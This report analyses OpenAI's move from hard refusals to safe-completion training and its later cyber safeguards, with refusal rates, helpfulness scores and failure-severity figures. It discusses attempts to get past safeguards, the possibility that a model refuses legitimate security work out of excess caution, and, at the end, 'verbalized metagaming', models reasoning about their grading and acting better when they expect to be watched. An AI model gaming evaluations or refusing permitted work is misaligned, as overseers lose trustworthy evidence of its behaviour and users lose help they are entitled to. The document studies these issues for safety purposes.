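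Among safe responses, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 rose slightly on most prompts and by more than 1 point on malicious ones. Part of that gain comes from how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, while a refusal that offers concrete alternatives can score 3, and the new reward trained the model to offer them. A model could therefore gain 2 points while withholding the same information as before.

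As a more independent check, reviewers from outside OpenAI compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

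The matched models provide better evidence than o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in design, training data and general ability. But the matched models differ in more than their rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the new one was trained to imitate examples that answered directly, gave limited guidance, or refused and suggested something else. The comparison can't separate the effect of these examples from the effects of grading violations by severity or rewarding partial help. It also doesn't test penalties against rewards, because both training methods discouraged unsafe responses. Most likely, the model benefited from having an acceptable option between full compliance and refusal.

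When the newer models failed, their failures tended to be less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses in total, so its lower percentage reflects fewer serious failures, not just more minor ones.

OpenAI confirms in GPT-5's system card (the safety report published with a model) that the released models used safe completions. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the method as building on the rule-based rewards developed for GPT-4. The company thus moved from adding the safety and helpfulness scores to multiplying them, so a very helpful answer can't make up for a severe violation.

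### Current safeguards

OpenAI's more recent reports describe combining trained refusals with filters. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations to detect cyber abuse, an approach similar to the first stage of Anthropic's later constitutional classifiers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it put more work into the model's own refusals. In tests of attempts to get around the safeguards against cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

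The share of requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. A filter behind the model that stopped 90% of these would cut the figures to about 4.1% and 0.9%. The real figures would probably be higher, because attacks that get past the model may also tend to get past the filter.

Astra may refuse more attacks because it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only because it is more cautious. Checking this would require data on how often both models refuse legitimate security work. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, but the models also differ in capability, so these results can't show whether rewards or penalties were responsible.

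Missed attacks also matter more than they used to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Models that reason about their own grading make all such results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning by a model about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model that behaves better when it expects grading could do well in a safety test and worse in ordinary use, whether its training used rewards or penalties. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in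 other settings.
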